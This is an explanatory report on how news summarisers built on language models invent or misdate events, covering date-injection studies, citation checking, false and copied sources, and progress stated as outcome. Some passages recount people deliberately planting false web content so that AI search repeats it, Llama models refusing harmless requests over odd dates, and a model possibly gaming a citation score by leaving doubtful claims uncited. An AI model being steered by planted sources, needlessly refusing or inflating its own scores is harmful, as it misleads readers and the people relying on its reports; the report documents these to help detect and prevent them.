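*ViAdminShift* separates these cases using a single event that changed thousands of facts on one day. On 1 July 2025 Vietnam cut its 63 provinces to 34, abolished all 696 of its districts and merged 10,035 communes and wards into 3,321. Official tables give the old and new unit for every address, which leaves little room for dispute about the right answer. Eleven provinces did not change and serve as a control. A typical question asks which province contains the commune of Hòa Hiệp in the former province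 of Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu. The answer since the reform is Ho Chi Minh City.

Phan and Nguyen put such questions to 67 models in three forms. One had no cue, another began with "as of" and a recent month, and the third mentioned the 2025 reorganisation. They counted a model as knowing about the reform if it named only the new province for at least half of the affected wards when the question mentioned the reorganisation. Only 20 models passed, though the true number may be slightly higher because technical faults spoiled three other runs. Only one of the 26 models they ran on their own machines passed. For most of the models that failed, neither cue made any difference.

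The 20 models that passed had the new information, but most rarely used it without a cue. Fourteen of them gave the new province alone for at most 11% of the affected wards, and their answers often named only the old one. The "as of" prefix raised six models to 100%, but a few others improved much less, including Claude Haiku 5.5, which reached 20%.

Part of this effect may come from a reasonable reading of the question, since someone who asks about an address in an abolished district might want the old province. Phan and Nguyen tested this by asking about wards under their current names. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 then gave the new province first in 85% to 93% of cases, so the question's wording explains much of the effect for those two models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash still gave the old province for 82% of the names that had also existed before the reform.

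The date prefix barely affected most of the stronger models' correct answers about unchanged provinces, but Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 began to assign wards in those provinces to a neighbouring one, and their accuracy there fell by about 20 points. Any such answer implies a merger that never took place, which makes this error the closest thing in the data to a fabricated event. Mentioning a change in the prompt is also risky. When the question referred to the reorganisation, three models that did not know about the reform started naming plausible new provinces, and one of them happened to be right 43% of the time. Given only a date, they were right in 1% to 8% of cases. A date therefore seems a safer cue than a hint that something has happened.

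### System prompt or question

Phan and Nguyen also compared putting the date in the system prompt, its usual place, with putting it in the question. They had not specified these experiments in advance, and each result comes from a single run on 80 questions about one reform. The questions named a ward and its old district but left out the province. The table shows the share of answers that named only the old province, with and without reasoning (the intermediate text that some models generate before they answer).

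| | "Today is ..." in the system prompt | "As of ..." at the start of the question |
|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 68–100% for ten of twelve models; 19% and 31% for the other two | 10–86% for seven of eight models; 1% for the other |
| With reasoning | 70–78% for GPT-6 and Kimi K3; 29–49% for GPT-6-Luna and Muse-Glimmer | 0% for seven of eight models; 31% for Muse-Glimmer |

With reasoning on and the date in the system prompt, Claude Fable 5.1 usually gave the new province first, while Claude Opus 5.5 named both provinces, almost always with the old one first. A human reader would probably understand that answer, but software that extracts the first province named would record the old one.

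The two columns differ in wording as well as position, so the researchers also swapped the wordings. Moving the "today is" sentence from the system prompt into the question reduced outdated answers for six of eight models without reasoning, by 14 to 76 percentage points. Putting the "as of" wording in the system prompt helped only three and made one worse. Position therefore has an effect apart from wording. Phan and Nguyen suggest that a date in the system prompt may indicate when the conversation takes place, while a date in the question limits which facts count as an answer.

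Letting the model look up the date worked poorly. The researchers offered six models a tool that returns the current date, without telling them to use it. With reasoning off, five never called it. GPT-6-Luna called it for 29% of the questions and gave the old province every time. Supplying the tool's result in advance, or stating the date earlier in the conversation, still left 69% to 99% of answers outdated. The best result, 29% outdated answers, came from GPT-6-Luna with reasoning on and an instruction to call the tool.

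For one model, though, the date in the system-level text made a large difference. Muse-Glimmer, an open model from Meta, normally receives a block of text stating its training cutoff and today's date. With that block, it named only the new province for 55% of the affected wards in the main test. Without the block, it did so for 9%. When the date was from before the reform, 99% of its answers named only the old province. Models may respond best to dates in the form they met during training. The OLMo results are consistent with this, since fine-tuning on dated prompts nearly doubled how often the model stated the right year.

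Adding dates to the sources had little effect. Phan and Nguyen gave seven small models, none of which knew about the reform, an old and a new passage about the same place. Between 14% and 30% of their answers were outdated, and including each passage's date reduced this by at most four points. How a model should resolve conflicts between old and new passages has more to do with the sources than with the current date.

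Phan and Nguyen warn that their numbers may not hold for other reforms or languages. Rates varied by up to ten points between repeated runs, and adding a neutral system prompt ("You are a helpful assistant") moved some results by up to 45 points. The questions also test memory, whereas a summariser works from an article, so the findings apply most directly to background the summary adds, such as the name of Port Ellery's mayor.

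### Hidden dates and their side effects

Many models receive a date that the application's developer never wrote. Open models come with a *chat template*, code that combines the system prompt and the user's message into the text the model reads. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) report in *The Date You Didn't Set* that templates for recent models from Meta, Mistral, IBM, Hugging Face and OpenAI insert a date, almost always today's. The IBM and Mistral templates they examined do this only when the developer supplies no system prompt, so adding one may remove the date without the developer noticing. The template for Llama 3.1 includes a date but does not take it from the computer's clock.

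Some providers, including OpenAI, add the date without showing it to the developer. *Dating the Model* reports that GPT-5.1 still had the correct date when the system prompt was empty. Phan and Nguyen asked GPT-5.5 for the date seven times through a reseller and got the right answer each time, but GPT-6 did not have the date through the same reseller. Asking the model for the date a few times through the same route as the application will show whether it has one, but not whether it will use it.

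An inserted date also affects answers that have nothing to do with time. *Dating the Model* reports tests of nine models with each day of 2024 as the date in the prompt and everything else held constant. Scores on the best and worst days differed by up to 6 points on multiple-choice questions, 14 on mathematics problems and 7 on programming tasks. No day was better for all models or all tasks. Rewording the system prompt had a similar effect, so the date seems to matter here mainly because it changes the text of the prompt.

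Comparing the best and worst of more than 300 days exaggerates what a user would notice. Zahran and colleagues instead compared pairs of ordinary dates between 2024 and 2026, using six models and four sets of tasks. The typical difference in score was 2.3 points, but 6.6% of individual answers switched between right and wrong. The score changed less because gains and losses largely cancelled out. Moving the date by a single day switched 4.3% of answers, about as many as changing how many requests the computer processed at once. The wording changed much more often. In five of the six models, more than two-thirds of answers differed by at least one character between two dates. A newsroom that summarizes the same article with the same model on two days should therefore expect different summaries, and it needs to keep the date with each summary to reproduce it later.

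Implausible dates can also cause refusals. Zahran and colleagues searched for the most damaging dates and found some that cut the accuracy of two Llama models by up to 36.5 points, all far from the present, in years such as 1941, 1963 and 3846. Much of the loss came from refusals in which the model compared the date with the training cutoff printed just above it in the template. Four other models also had a cutoff in their templates but did not refuse in this way. No date between 2024 and 2026 caused a statistically significant loss of accuracy in any model, or a significant rise in refusals of harmless requests. The two dates a faulty clock is most likely to show, 1 January 1970 and 1 January 2000, did no more harm than ordinary dates.

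### A worked prompt

None of these five papers tests whether date injection reduces fabricated events in summaries, and *Dating the Model* lists summarisation among the tasks that researchers have yet to study. The following prompt for the Port Ellery story therefore rests on indirect evidence. This part goes in the system prompt:

> Today is Wednesday, 7 October 2026 (UTC). Your training data ends around January 2026, so you will not recognise some events since then. That is not a reason to treat a report as false, satirical or fictional. If a supplied source is more recent than your training data and contradicts what you remember, follow the source.

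The request itself repeats the date:

> As of 7 October 2026, summarise the article below in three sentences.

Van Adrichem and colleagues support the opening line by showing that many models can pick up a year from the system prompt, and the Muse-Glimmer result supports it too. The table of placements shows that the line often isn't enough by itself. Writing out the month avoids the ambiguity of "7/10/2026", which an American reader would take for 10 July. The time zone matters around midnight. At 23:30 UTC on 13 October, it is already the morning of 14 October in Tokyo, so a summary for readers there should say that the hearing is today. Writing out the month and including the time zone are common sense, but none of the papers tests either.

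There is little evidence that stating the training cutoff helps. Wallat and colleagues saw mostly small gains from a prefix that gave both the cutoff and the current date, and Muse-Glimmer's template also includes both, so the effect of the cutoff alone is unclear. The Llama refusals suggest that developers should make sure the current date given with it is correct. Developers should use the provider's published cutoff and leave the line out if they don't know it, since a guess could lead the model to reject correct information from its training.

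The reassurance about unfamiliar events is meant to address the problem described in the Gemini accounts. A reader's comment on *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* suggests that developers do something similar in training, by telling a model that recent search results will surprise it as much as they would surprise someone who had spent months in a cave. Nobody in these accounts tested such a sentence, and it could in principle make a model too ready to accept a hoax.

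Phan and Nguyen's results partly support the rule that later sources outrank memory. When they supplied a passage written after the reform, small models that had no information about it answered 71% to 98% of questions correctly, without being instructed to prefer the passage. An explicit rule may help in the remaining cases, but they did not test one. The rule needs to be limited to later sources, because one that favoured every source over memory would also favour a story from March in which Daniel Hale is still mayor.

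Repeating the date in the request has the strongest evidence of the five measures. In the Vietnamese tests, it reduced outdated answers for nearly every model, and with reasoning turned on, it eliminated them for seven of eight. The date prefix in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* also supports this measure. Two models began to invent changes when given a date, so anyone who adds one should also test it on articles about places and people whose circumstances have not changed.

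Suppose the newsroom runs the prompt again on 21 October, with the new date and the same article. The model can now infer that the day of the hearing has passed, but the article doesn't cover what happened, so the model might invent a ruling. It needs a newer document to report what the court did.

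## Supplying sources and tying each claim to one

Retrieval has to find that newer document, but a model that has the right document in its input can still add to it or override it. The usual safeguard is to have the model write from a fixed set of passages and record which passage supports each claim. This catches claims that the passages don't support, but not false passages, and citing a false passage can make a false claim look well supported.

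### From documents to a cited draft

Suppose a search on 7 October for the Port Ellery dispute returns four documents: the newspaper story of 6 October, the same story on a regional news site, the council's June minutes, and a March story that names Daniel Hale as mayor.

The newsroom first selects the documents relevant to the story and records each one's publication date and the dates of the events it describes. These dates can differ: the newspaper story of 6 October covers a vote in June and a hearing on 14 October. Software should convert phrases such as "next week" into calendar dates, because they become ambiguous when a passage is separated from its page. The March story is not a reliable source for who is mayor in October. Removing it is safer than leaving it in with a date, because dates on passages barely helped the small models that Phan and Nguyen tested on mixed old and new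 text.

The newsroom then removes duplicate articles. The regional site reprinted the newspaper's text, so its page adds no information. Someone should compare the two versions before deleting one, in case the later version contains a correction.

The model does the rest. In *quote-first prompting*, it copies out the relevant passages word for word before it writes anything, and then writes from those passages alone. The prompt might read:

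> Copy from the documents below, word for word, the passages you need for a three-sentence summary. Label each with its document and date. Then write the summary using only those passages, and after each sentence list the passages that support it. Leave out anything that no passage supports.

The result would look like this:

| Sentence in the summary | Supporting passage | Document |
|---|---|---|
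| A regional court will hear a challenge to the closure of the Marsh Lane ferry terminal on 14 October. | "A regional court will hear a challenge next week, on 14 October, to the city's plan to close the Marsh Lane ferry terminal." | Newspaper, 6 October |
| The dockworkers' union argues that the council skipped a required consultation. | "The dockworkers' union brought the case"; "The union argues that the council skipped a public consultation that the law requires." | Newspaper, 6 October |
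| The council approved the closure in June by seven votes to four. | "Motion to close Marsh Lane terminal: 7 for, 4 against. Carried." | Council minutes, June |

An invented ruling would have no passage beside it, so the model should leave it out. The middle row needs two passages because the one containing the argument says only "the union". The minutes are a better source for the vote than the newspaper because they are the council's own record.

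Word-for-word copying also makes the passages easy to verify, because ordinary software can search the document for each quotation. If the search fails, the model has altered or invented the text. Some providers offer a similar function. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) mentions Anthropic's Citations API, which links each reference to exact character positions in the source document. But a genuine quotation can mislead if the model cuts it off before a qualification or presents the union's argument as a finding.

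Labels can also get mixed up when several AI agents contribute research notes. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), which studies such systems, warns its human annotators that each note has its own reference numbering, so reference 3 in one note may be a different document from reference 3 in another. Giving each document a single label for the whole job avoids this.

Some systems write the text first and look for citations afterwards. Onweller and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Saxena and colleagues, which found a trade-off between how many claims receive a citation and how many of the citations are correct. A further risk for news is that the model may have written the claim from memory, and the search then looks for a page that seems to agree with it.

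### Why supplied text does not end invention

Supplying an article removes many of the gaps that a model would otherwise fill from memory. But the model still draws on its training when it writes the summary, and nothing forces it to stay within the article.

The GDELT Project, which monitors news coverage around the world, demonstrated this with a made-up television transcript. It contained two stories, one about Donald Trump announcing another run for president and one about Joe Biden travelling to China the next week to discuss Ukraine. According to the project's *Hallucinating Detail In Simple Summaries*, an early Google model called Bison-32K identified both stories but added the year 2024, the Mar-a-Lago estate and two campaign slogans. It also wrote that Biden would meet Xi Jinping and that they would discuss trade and climate change. In 2022, Trump did announce a 2024 campaign at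 Mar-a-Lago, so the year and place are correct but unsourced. The meeting with Xi is closer to a fabricated event, since the transcript mentioned only a trip.

Adding "Do not use any information beyond what is in the transcript below" changed one slogan and little else. Temperature controls how random the model's word choices are. Setting it to zero removed a slogan but left the other additions. At 0.99, the model invented a third story, about a winter storm on the East Coast.

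The same prompt without a transcript produced four complete news stories, including one about a study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* linking mobile phones to cancer. An automated summariser can also lack source text when a search returns nothing or a page fails to load, so the software should stop at that point instead of sending the prompt to the model.

A second example, from the GDELT Project's *Frontier AI Grand Challenge Problems*, involves a real event. After South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, the project gave several leading models up-to-date reports about it. The models moved the events to another country, often substituting the country or head of state from an earlier coup or declaration of martial law. The author attributes this to models favouring patterns from the past, whereas news reports what has changed. A model processes the supplied text with the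 same trained weights as everything else, so it may "correct" an unusual fact to a more familiar one.

The evidence is too thin to support the author's conclusion that news and large models are fundamentally incompatible. Both posts are informal accounts by one author, and the martial-law example omits the model names, the prompts and how often the error occurred. Phan and Nguyen's results also count against the conclusion, since small models with no knowledge of Vietnam's reform mostly answered correctly when given a passage about it. A model can therefore use surprising information from its input, but an editor should take extra care to check the names and places in an unusual story.

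### Two drafting methods with measured results

Both of the following studies test extracting facts from the article before writing the summary. This is related to quote-first prompting, which neither study tests.

*NewsLensAI* (Maheshwari, Taploo and Khudabukhsh, 2026) used named entity recognition, software that finds the names of people, organisations and places in a text, to list the names in each article. It put these names into the prompt to keep the summary tied to the article, along with other distinctive terms, such as those for legislation and events, selected by a statistical measure of a word's importance to a document. In a test on 1,500 news articles with Llama 3 and Gemini 1.5, the lists reduced invented entities by about 60%.

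This method should help with errors such as "Mayor Daniel Hale", because Hale's name is not on the list. It offers little protection against errors such as "The court has blocked the closure of the Marsh Lane ferry terminal", in which every name comes from the article. The 60% is a relative reduction, so it could mean a fall from 50 invented names per hundred summaries to 20, or from five to two.

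The other main result is a rise in BERTScore from 0.80 to 0.88. BERTScore uses a language model to compare the words of two texts by meaning. A summary that reports a ruling and one that reports an upcoming hearing can both score high against the same article, so a higher score doesn't show that a summary contains fewer false events. The summaries also tended to moderate the political slant of articles with strong views, which may suit some publishers but changes what the source said.

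*NTS-CoT* (Lyu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) is about timelines, which condense many articles into a list of dates with a short summary for each. In a preliminary check of 1,500 articles, volunteers found unfaithful content in 28.6% of a language model's summaries.

Their method makes the model reason in steps. For each article, it first answers five questions: what happened, who was involved, where, when, and with what result. It then writes a one-sentence summary from the article and its own answers. The system groups summaries of the same event and gives each date *t* a score:

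score(*t*) = α × (number of links to the date) + (1 − α) × (number of summaries in its group)

The links come from articles that mention the date. In the main tests, α was 0.5. For each of the highest-scoring dates, the model merges the summaries, lists causal links between them and revises the text to reflect those links. In one example, this step expanded "Saleh arrives in the United States" by adding that he came for medical treatment.

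Three student volunteers compared the new method's results with those of an earlier system, LLM-TLS, using 217 pairs of summaries from 30 timelines. The summaries in each pair described the same date. The students preferred the new method for faithfulness in 147 pairs (67.74%) and for completeness in 118 (54.38%). The completeness result is close enough to half that chance could explain it.

The students' preferences don't measure how often either system made errors, because a student can prefer one summary when both are faulty or both are accurate. The comparison also left out dates missing from the expert-written reference timeline, so the students never saw events that either system invented for those dates.

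The paper treats a higher word overlap with the reference timeline as a sign of fewer hallucinations, but its own example casts doubt on this. LLM-TLS reported that the US Senate had voted to convict Bill Clinton in 1999, although it had acquitted him. "Convict" reverses the outcome, but the rest of the sentence can still match the reference. The new method reported the acquittal correctly but added that it had sparked "a media frenzy", which the reference timeline doesn't mention. The phrase resembles the unsupported closing remarks that Roy found in summaries of news from Québec.

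The gains in overlap were also uneven. The single-word score was 0.116 on one collection of articles, compared with 0.094 for LLM-TLS, but both methods scored 0.075 on another. On the first collection, an ordinary prompt with one worked example reached 0.110. Removing the five questions lowered the score there to 0.092, while removing the causal step hardly changed the score on any collection. A newsroom could reasonably skip the causal step, because asking a model how one event influenced another can lead it to state connections that no article reports.

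The question "What is the result of this?" also needs to change, because it presupposes that there is one. The Port Ellery article reports no result, so the prompt should explicitly allow the answer "none reported". All the main tests used Llama3-8B, a small model from 2024, and current models may gain more or less from such prompting.

### Citations to sources that do not exist

A citation can fail because its source does not exist, does not support the claim, or supports the claim but is wrong, and each failure needs its own test.

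Checking that a cited news article exists means finding it on the publisher's own site and comparing its headline and date with the citation, because a real outlet can be cited for a story it never ran. In July 2026, researchers asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally. It attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) traces the claim to a fake *Le Point* video spread by pro-Russian websites and Russian state media.

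For a research paper, the checker looks up the identifier, usually a DOI (a permanent code that publishers register for each article), and confirms that the registered title and authors match the citation. All three details need checking because a citation can attach a real identifier to the wrong paper or credit an invented title to real researchers. A preprint and its journal version can have different identifiers and sometimes different titles, so the checker should investigate a mismatch before calling the paper invented.

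Models should copy references from a search result or database and never supply them from memory. Onweller and colleagues cite a 2024 benchmark, CiteME, in which language models identified the correct paper for a citation only 4% to 18% of the time.

A failed link is weaker evidence than a missing record, because the page may be behind a paywall or the site may block automated visitors. Links are the part of a citation that recent systems handle best. Onweller and colleagues had 14 models use web search to write research reports from a set of 130 queries. In reports by the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, between 94% and 100% of links worked.

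### Citations that do not support the claim

The checker determines whether the cited passage alone establishes every part of the claim, including dates, quantities and conditions. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for AI research reports, gives its automated judge five possible verdicts: supported, partially supported, contradicted, insufficient material and not cited. A claim is partially supported if the source establishes only one part of it. The judge reads passages from the source itself rather than search snippets, which can omit qualifications.

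The benchmark scores the truth of the claim separately and may use other sources to check it, but a citation is still wrong if the cited source doesn't support the claim. For example, if a summary cites the newspaper for a vote of seven to four, the number is right but the citation is wrong, and the summary should cite the minutes instead.

A strict checker can also reject good citations. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* instructs annotators to search for paraphrases because the exact words may not appear in the source. The citation may also be in an earlier sentence or at the end of the text.

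*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) is the largest recent measurement of how often cited pages support the claims in AI summaries. The researchers ran 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026, split the resulting overviews into 98,020 claims, and compared each claim with the cited pages. The pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. They conflicted with 4.1%, and the text the researchers could retrieve did not address another 7.0%. Support for some of that 7.0% may have been in parts of the pages that their software could not read.

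Overviews that cited more credible sites were not much more likely to represent those sites accurately. Choosing better sources is still worthwhile, but it does not replace comparing each claim with the passage cited for it.

Onweller and colleagues found much lower support in longer research reports. They checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. The table shows six of the 14 models.

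| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who clicks a link and finds a page on the right topic has therefore learned little about whether the claim is accurate. The rates of support may be somewhat too low, because the software applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including any it was not meant to cover. The researchers also used a language model as the judge, calibrating it against a human review of 50 to 100 of its decisions. Newer versions have replaced most of the models tested.

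More searching made the citations worse. When the researchers raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the share of supported facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages remained relevant. The researchers suspect that the models mix up facts when they have to combine many passages. For a short news summary, this favours supplying a few well-chosen documents rather than everything the search returns.

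Support rates also depend on which claims a study counts. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) calculates one rate among cited claims and another among all claims. If a summary makes ten claims and cites sources for five, and those sources support four of the five, it scores 80% on the first measure and 40% on the second. A model could raise the first score by leaving its doubtful claims uncited.

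Neither rate shows whether the model chose the right sources. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) tested a small model on a collection of research papers. In one setting, the cited papers supported 58.1% of the model's cited claims, but the model used only 39.6% of the relevant sources, a measure called recall. The paper warns that a model with high support and low recall is confidently citing the wrong sources.

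### Reading beyond the abstract

A summary of research can match the paper's abstract and still misrepresent the results. The abstract of *NTS-CoT* states that the method outperforms state-of-the-art baselines. It doesn't mention that on one of the three collections, two older systems that select sentences from the articles did slightly better on all three measures. It also omits Lyu and colleagues' argument that word overlap favours such systems because the reference timelines consist of sentences from the news.

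The abstract of *Cited but Not Verified* can mislead in a different way. It reports that accuracy dropped by about 42% on average with more searching, but this figure is the average of two models' falls of 62 and 22 percentage points. A summary that treated it as a relative change would say that accuracy fell from 80% to about 46%, which matches neither model.

To avoid such errors, the summariser should take the supporting passage for a finding from the results section, and details of who took part and for how long from the methods section. For the migraine trial described earlier, it needs to find that 80 adults took part for twelve weeks before it writes that the drug works. If only the abstract is available, the summary can attribute the finding to the abstract.

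### Sources that are wrong

A false source passes both previous tests, since the page exists and contains the claim. The test for this is to look for evidence that does not depend on that page, preferably from someone in a position to know. For a court ruling, this would be the court's record. For a contest, it might be the organiser or a reporter who was there.

In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain showed what happens without this test by publishing an article on his personal website titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". He ranked himself first, citing a recent contest in South Dakota. The News' *You can easily trick AI into spreading lies, experts warn* reports that the contest never took place. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, as Germain recalls in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*.

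An answer based on Germain's article would faithfully summarize a fabricated event. The trick was easy partly because the subject was so obscure. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that almost nobody searches for it, so his page had little competition. A false claim about a well-known event would usually have to compete with accurate reports.

In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's Search Assist feature falsely reported that Donald Trump and JD Vance had died of rabies. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* traces the story to a joke about Vance in a Reddit group that tries to feed false information to AI models. A site called WKNA49 then reported Trump's death as news.

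According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), a DuckDuckGo Search Assist answer cited a WKNA49 article that supported a false claim, along with an unrelated ABC News report that did not support it. Together, the two citations could look like independent confirmation. DuckDuckGo describes Search Assist answers as linking to one or two sources, which gives readers little to compare. The company said that someone had "deliberately tricked" the feature, and it corrected the result.

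Here the lack of other reports was strong evidence against the story, because the death of a US president would be front-page news everywhere. The same reasoning does not work for the Port Ellery hearing, which only one local newspaper may cover. Rejecting every claim with a single source would exclude a lot of accurate local news. The summary can include such a claim and name the newspaper.

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported in August that several chatbots gave it misinformation when it tested them on false claims already in circulation, including claims about AI-generated images, wars and royal quarrels. This happened both before and after the charity published articles on the claims, so publishing a correction did not guarantee that a model would use it.

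A test by NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, had more encouraging results. In mid-July 2026, they asked six chatbots with web access 30 questions about false stories from Russia, China and Iran. Half the questions were neutral, and half assumed the story was true. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. They failed to challenge false stories less often than the first page of ordinary search results, but the AI summaries above those results failed more often.

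NewsGuard had already fact-checked all 15 stories behind the questions, which may have made the task easier than judging a new rumour. NPR also quotes a working paper by Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich. Consistent with the hot-dog case, the paper found more errors where questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce.

Full Fact also runs a regular benchmark and published the first results in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, the charity asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. The chatbots usually answered correctly and resisted well-established misinformation.

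Gemini made an error using real figures when asked how many migrants had reached Britain by small boat in the first half of 2026. It subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from the total to 1 August, 14,526, so its answer of 12,210 included the people who arrived on 1 August. No source gave that result. When a summary contains a calculated number, it should cite a passage for each input and show the calculation, so that an editor can see which dates it covers.

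### Why copies count as one source

Several pages that repeat the same report provide only as much evidence as the original. Suppose a reporter gets one vote count in ten wrong. If three reporters attend a council meeting and count separately, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If only one attends and the other two copy her story, all three articles are wrong whenever hers is, so the chance is one in ten.

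Reputable outlets can copy false stories. In June 2025, a false report that China had sent a military cargo plane to Iran reached News.com.au, an Australian site with a perfect trust score from NewsGuard. A filter that admitted only highly rated outlets would not have stopped it. NewsGuard found that such copying had flooded search results with the claim, which chatbots then presented as fact.

To find copies, the newsroom can look for identical sentences, the same unusual mistake, or a credit to the same news agency. It should then trace each claim to whoever first reported it and count that source once. Two outlets may use the same agency report for one claim and their own reporters for another, so the newsroom has to check each claim separately. Different wording doesn't prove independence, because an outlet can rewrite a story without checking it.

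Copies can distort automated selection too. The scoring formula in *NTS-CoT* gives a date more weight when more summaries describe the same event, so ten reprints of an agency story would inflate the date's weight unless the newsroom removed them first. In Port Ellery, the newspaper and the regional site both report a vote of nine to two, and only the minutes give the correct count of seven to four. A summariser that chose the count found on the most pages would get it wrong.

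## Stating that no outcome has been confirmed

Comparing sources could settle the vote count in Port Ellery because the council had already voted. When an event has not happened yet, or nobody has reported its result, there is no correct result to find, and the summary should make that clear. An *outcome statement* is a sentence saying that the sources confirm no outcome as of a given date.

### A champion before the final

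On Friday 3 January 2025, some iPhone users received an alert, apparently from the BBC News app, that read "Luke Littler won PDC World Championship". Littler, a darts player, had won his semi-final the night before and was not due to play the final until that evening. According to the BBC's *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final*, the broadcaster had sent a story about the semi-final, and Apple's AI software had condensed it and two other headlines into one message. No source could have supported the alert when it appeared, regardless of who won that evening.

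An alert for some users of the BBC Sport app correctly described the final as a match that Littler "faces". It then misidentified the Spanish tennis player Rafael Nadal as Brazilian and falsely stated that he had come out as gay. Each phone combines the alerts its owner has received, so the software can summarize the same event correctly on one phone and incorrectly on another.

Other alerts reported that a process had reached a later stage than it had. The software developer Willison (2024) describes how a *New York Times* headline about an International Criminal Court arrest warrant became "Netanyahu arrested". Pearl (2026), in *Apple to Reportedly Take Another Stab at Mixing AI and News*, recalls an alert that the US Senate had confirmed Pam Bondi as attorney general and Marco Rubio as secretary of state, when it had not yet done so. The next day, an alert reported that the Senate had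 confirmed Rubio's replacement as senator, although the governor of Florida fills that seat without a Senate vote.

The BBC had first complained in December 2024, about a different false alert. Engadget's *Apple will more clearly label Apple Intelligence notification summaries soon* reports that Apple replied in January by promising clearer labels. Readers would have learned from a label that software wrote the sentence, but not that the final was still to come. On 16 January, a test version of iOS 18.3 switched off the summaries for news and entertainment apps, according to MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* (2025). The BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* quotes Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, as saying the feature should stay off until there was "zero risk" of inaccurate headlines.

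Apple brought back notification summaries for news in iOS 26 without promising that they would be accurate. AppleInsider's *Apple brings back notification summaries for news in iOS 26* describes the option in a test version, with a warning in red: "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines. Verify information." 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here's what's new* lists the news summaries among the features of iOS 26. In August 2026, Pearl wrote that the summaries still carried the red warning and that Apple was reportedly negotiating with publishers to supply news to its Siri assistant. Apple's *iPhone User Guide* for iOS 27 still describes notification summaries, and users can choose which notifications to include.

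### How a plan or process becomes a result

News stories often show how far an event has progressed with one or two words, such as "semi-final", "warrant", "nominee" or "due to". A summariser that drops these words still produces a fluent sentence. *InFi-Check* (2026), which classifies factual errors, has a category for predictions restated as facts. In its example, a forecast that 2023 "should still reach" $9 billion in domestic box-office takings becomes a statement that 2023 "reached" it.

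The wording of an action in progress can also suggest a result. If athletes were running, it follows that they ran. If a carpenter was building a gazebo, it does not follow that he built one, because he may have stopped halfway. Linguists call this difference the *imperfective paradox*. Writing PROG for the "was doing" form and ⊨ for "entails":

PROG(run) ⊨ run

PROG(build a house) ⊭ build a house

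The difference is whether the action has a built-in endpoint. Running has none, so even part of a run counts as running, but building a house produces a house only when the work is complete. In research news, a hospital that "was recruiting patients" did recruit patients, but one that "was recruiting 200 patients" may have stopped at 90.

In *The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models*, Ma and Miyao (2026) tested whether models' answers reflect this difference. They built 400 short examples from 100 verbs with an endpoint and 100 without. Each example gave a statement and a conclusion, and the model had to label the conclusion true, false or unknown.

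| Statement | Conclusion | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| The carpenter was building a gazebo. | He built a gazebo. | Unknown |
| The carpenter was building a gazebo, but a storm destroyed it before he finished. | He built a gazebo. | False |
| The athletes were running on the track. | They ran on the track. | True |
| The athletes were running on the track, but it started to hail. | They ran on the track. | True |

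The test covered seven open models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. The basic prompt told them to act as strict logicians and use only the text. Six of the seven still answered "true" for 94% to 100% of the unfinished tasks in the first row, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 53%. Even when the statement described an interruption that prevented completion, the models answered in 46% to 75% of cases that the person had completed the task.

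Ma and Miyao then tried three other prompts. One explained the grammatical rule. Another asked the model to reason about whether the action had an endpoint and had reached it. The last asked it to imagine three ways the action might have failed to reach its result. The table shows their figures, averaged over the seven models, for statements that mention no interruption.

| Prompt | Wrongly infers that the task was completed | Correctly infers that the activity took place |
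|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 91% | 99% |
| Grammatical rule | 62% | 94% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 33% | 60% |
| Imagined interruptions | 19% | 22% |

The prompts that prevented the most false completions also made models reject sound conclusions. When prompted to imagine interruptions, Llama-3.1-8B never falsely inferred completion, but it also never accepted that athletes who were running had run. Ma and Miyao's combined score makes this problem easy to miss. It is the rate of correctly accepted activities minus the rate of false completions, so a perfect model scores 1. Llama scored 0 both with the basic prompt, because it accepted nearly everything, and with the imagined interruptions, because it accepted nothing.

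Larger models generally did better, but not with every increase in size. In the Qwen2.5 family, the rate of false completions was 100% at 1.5 billion parameters, 53% at 7 billion, 61% at 14 billion, 9% at 32 billion and 16% at 72 billion. The largest model gave the correct answer, "false", for only 43% of the interrupted tasks.

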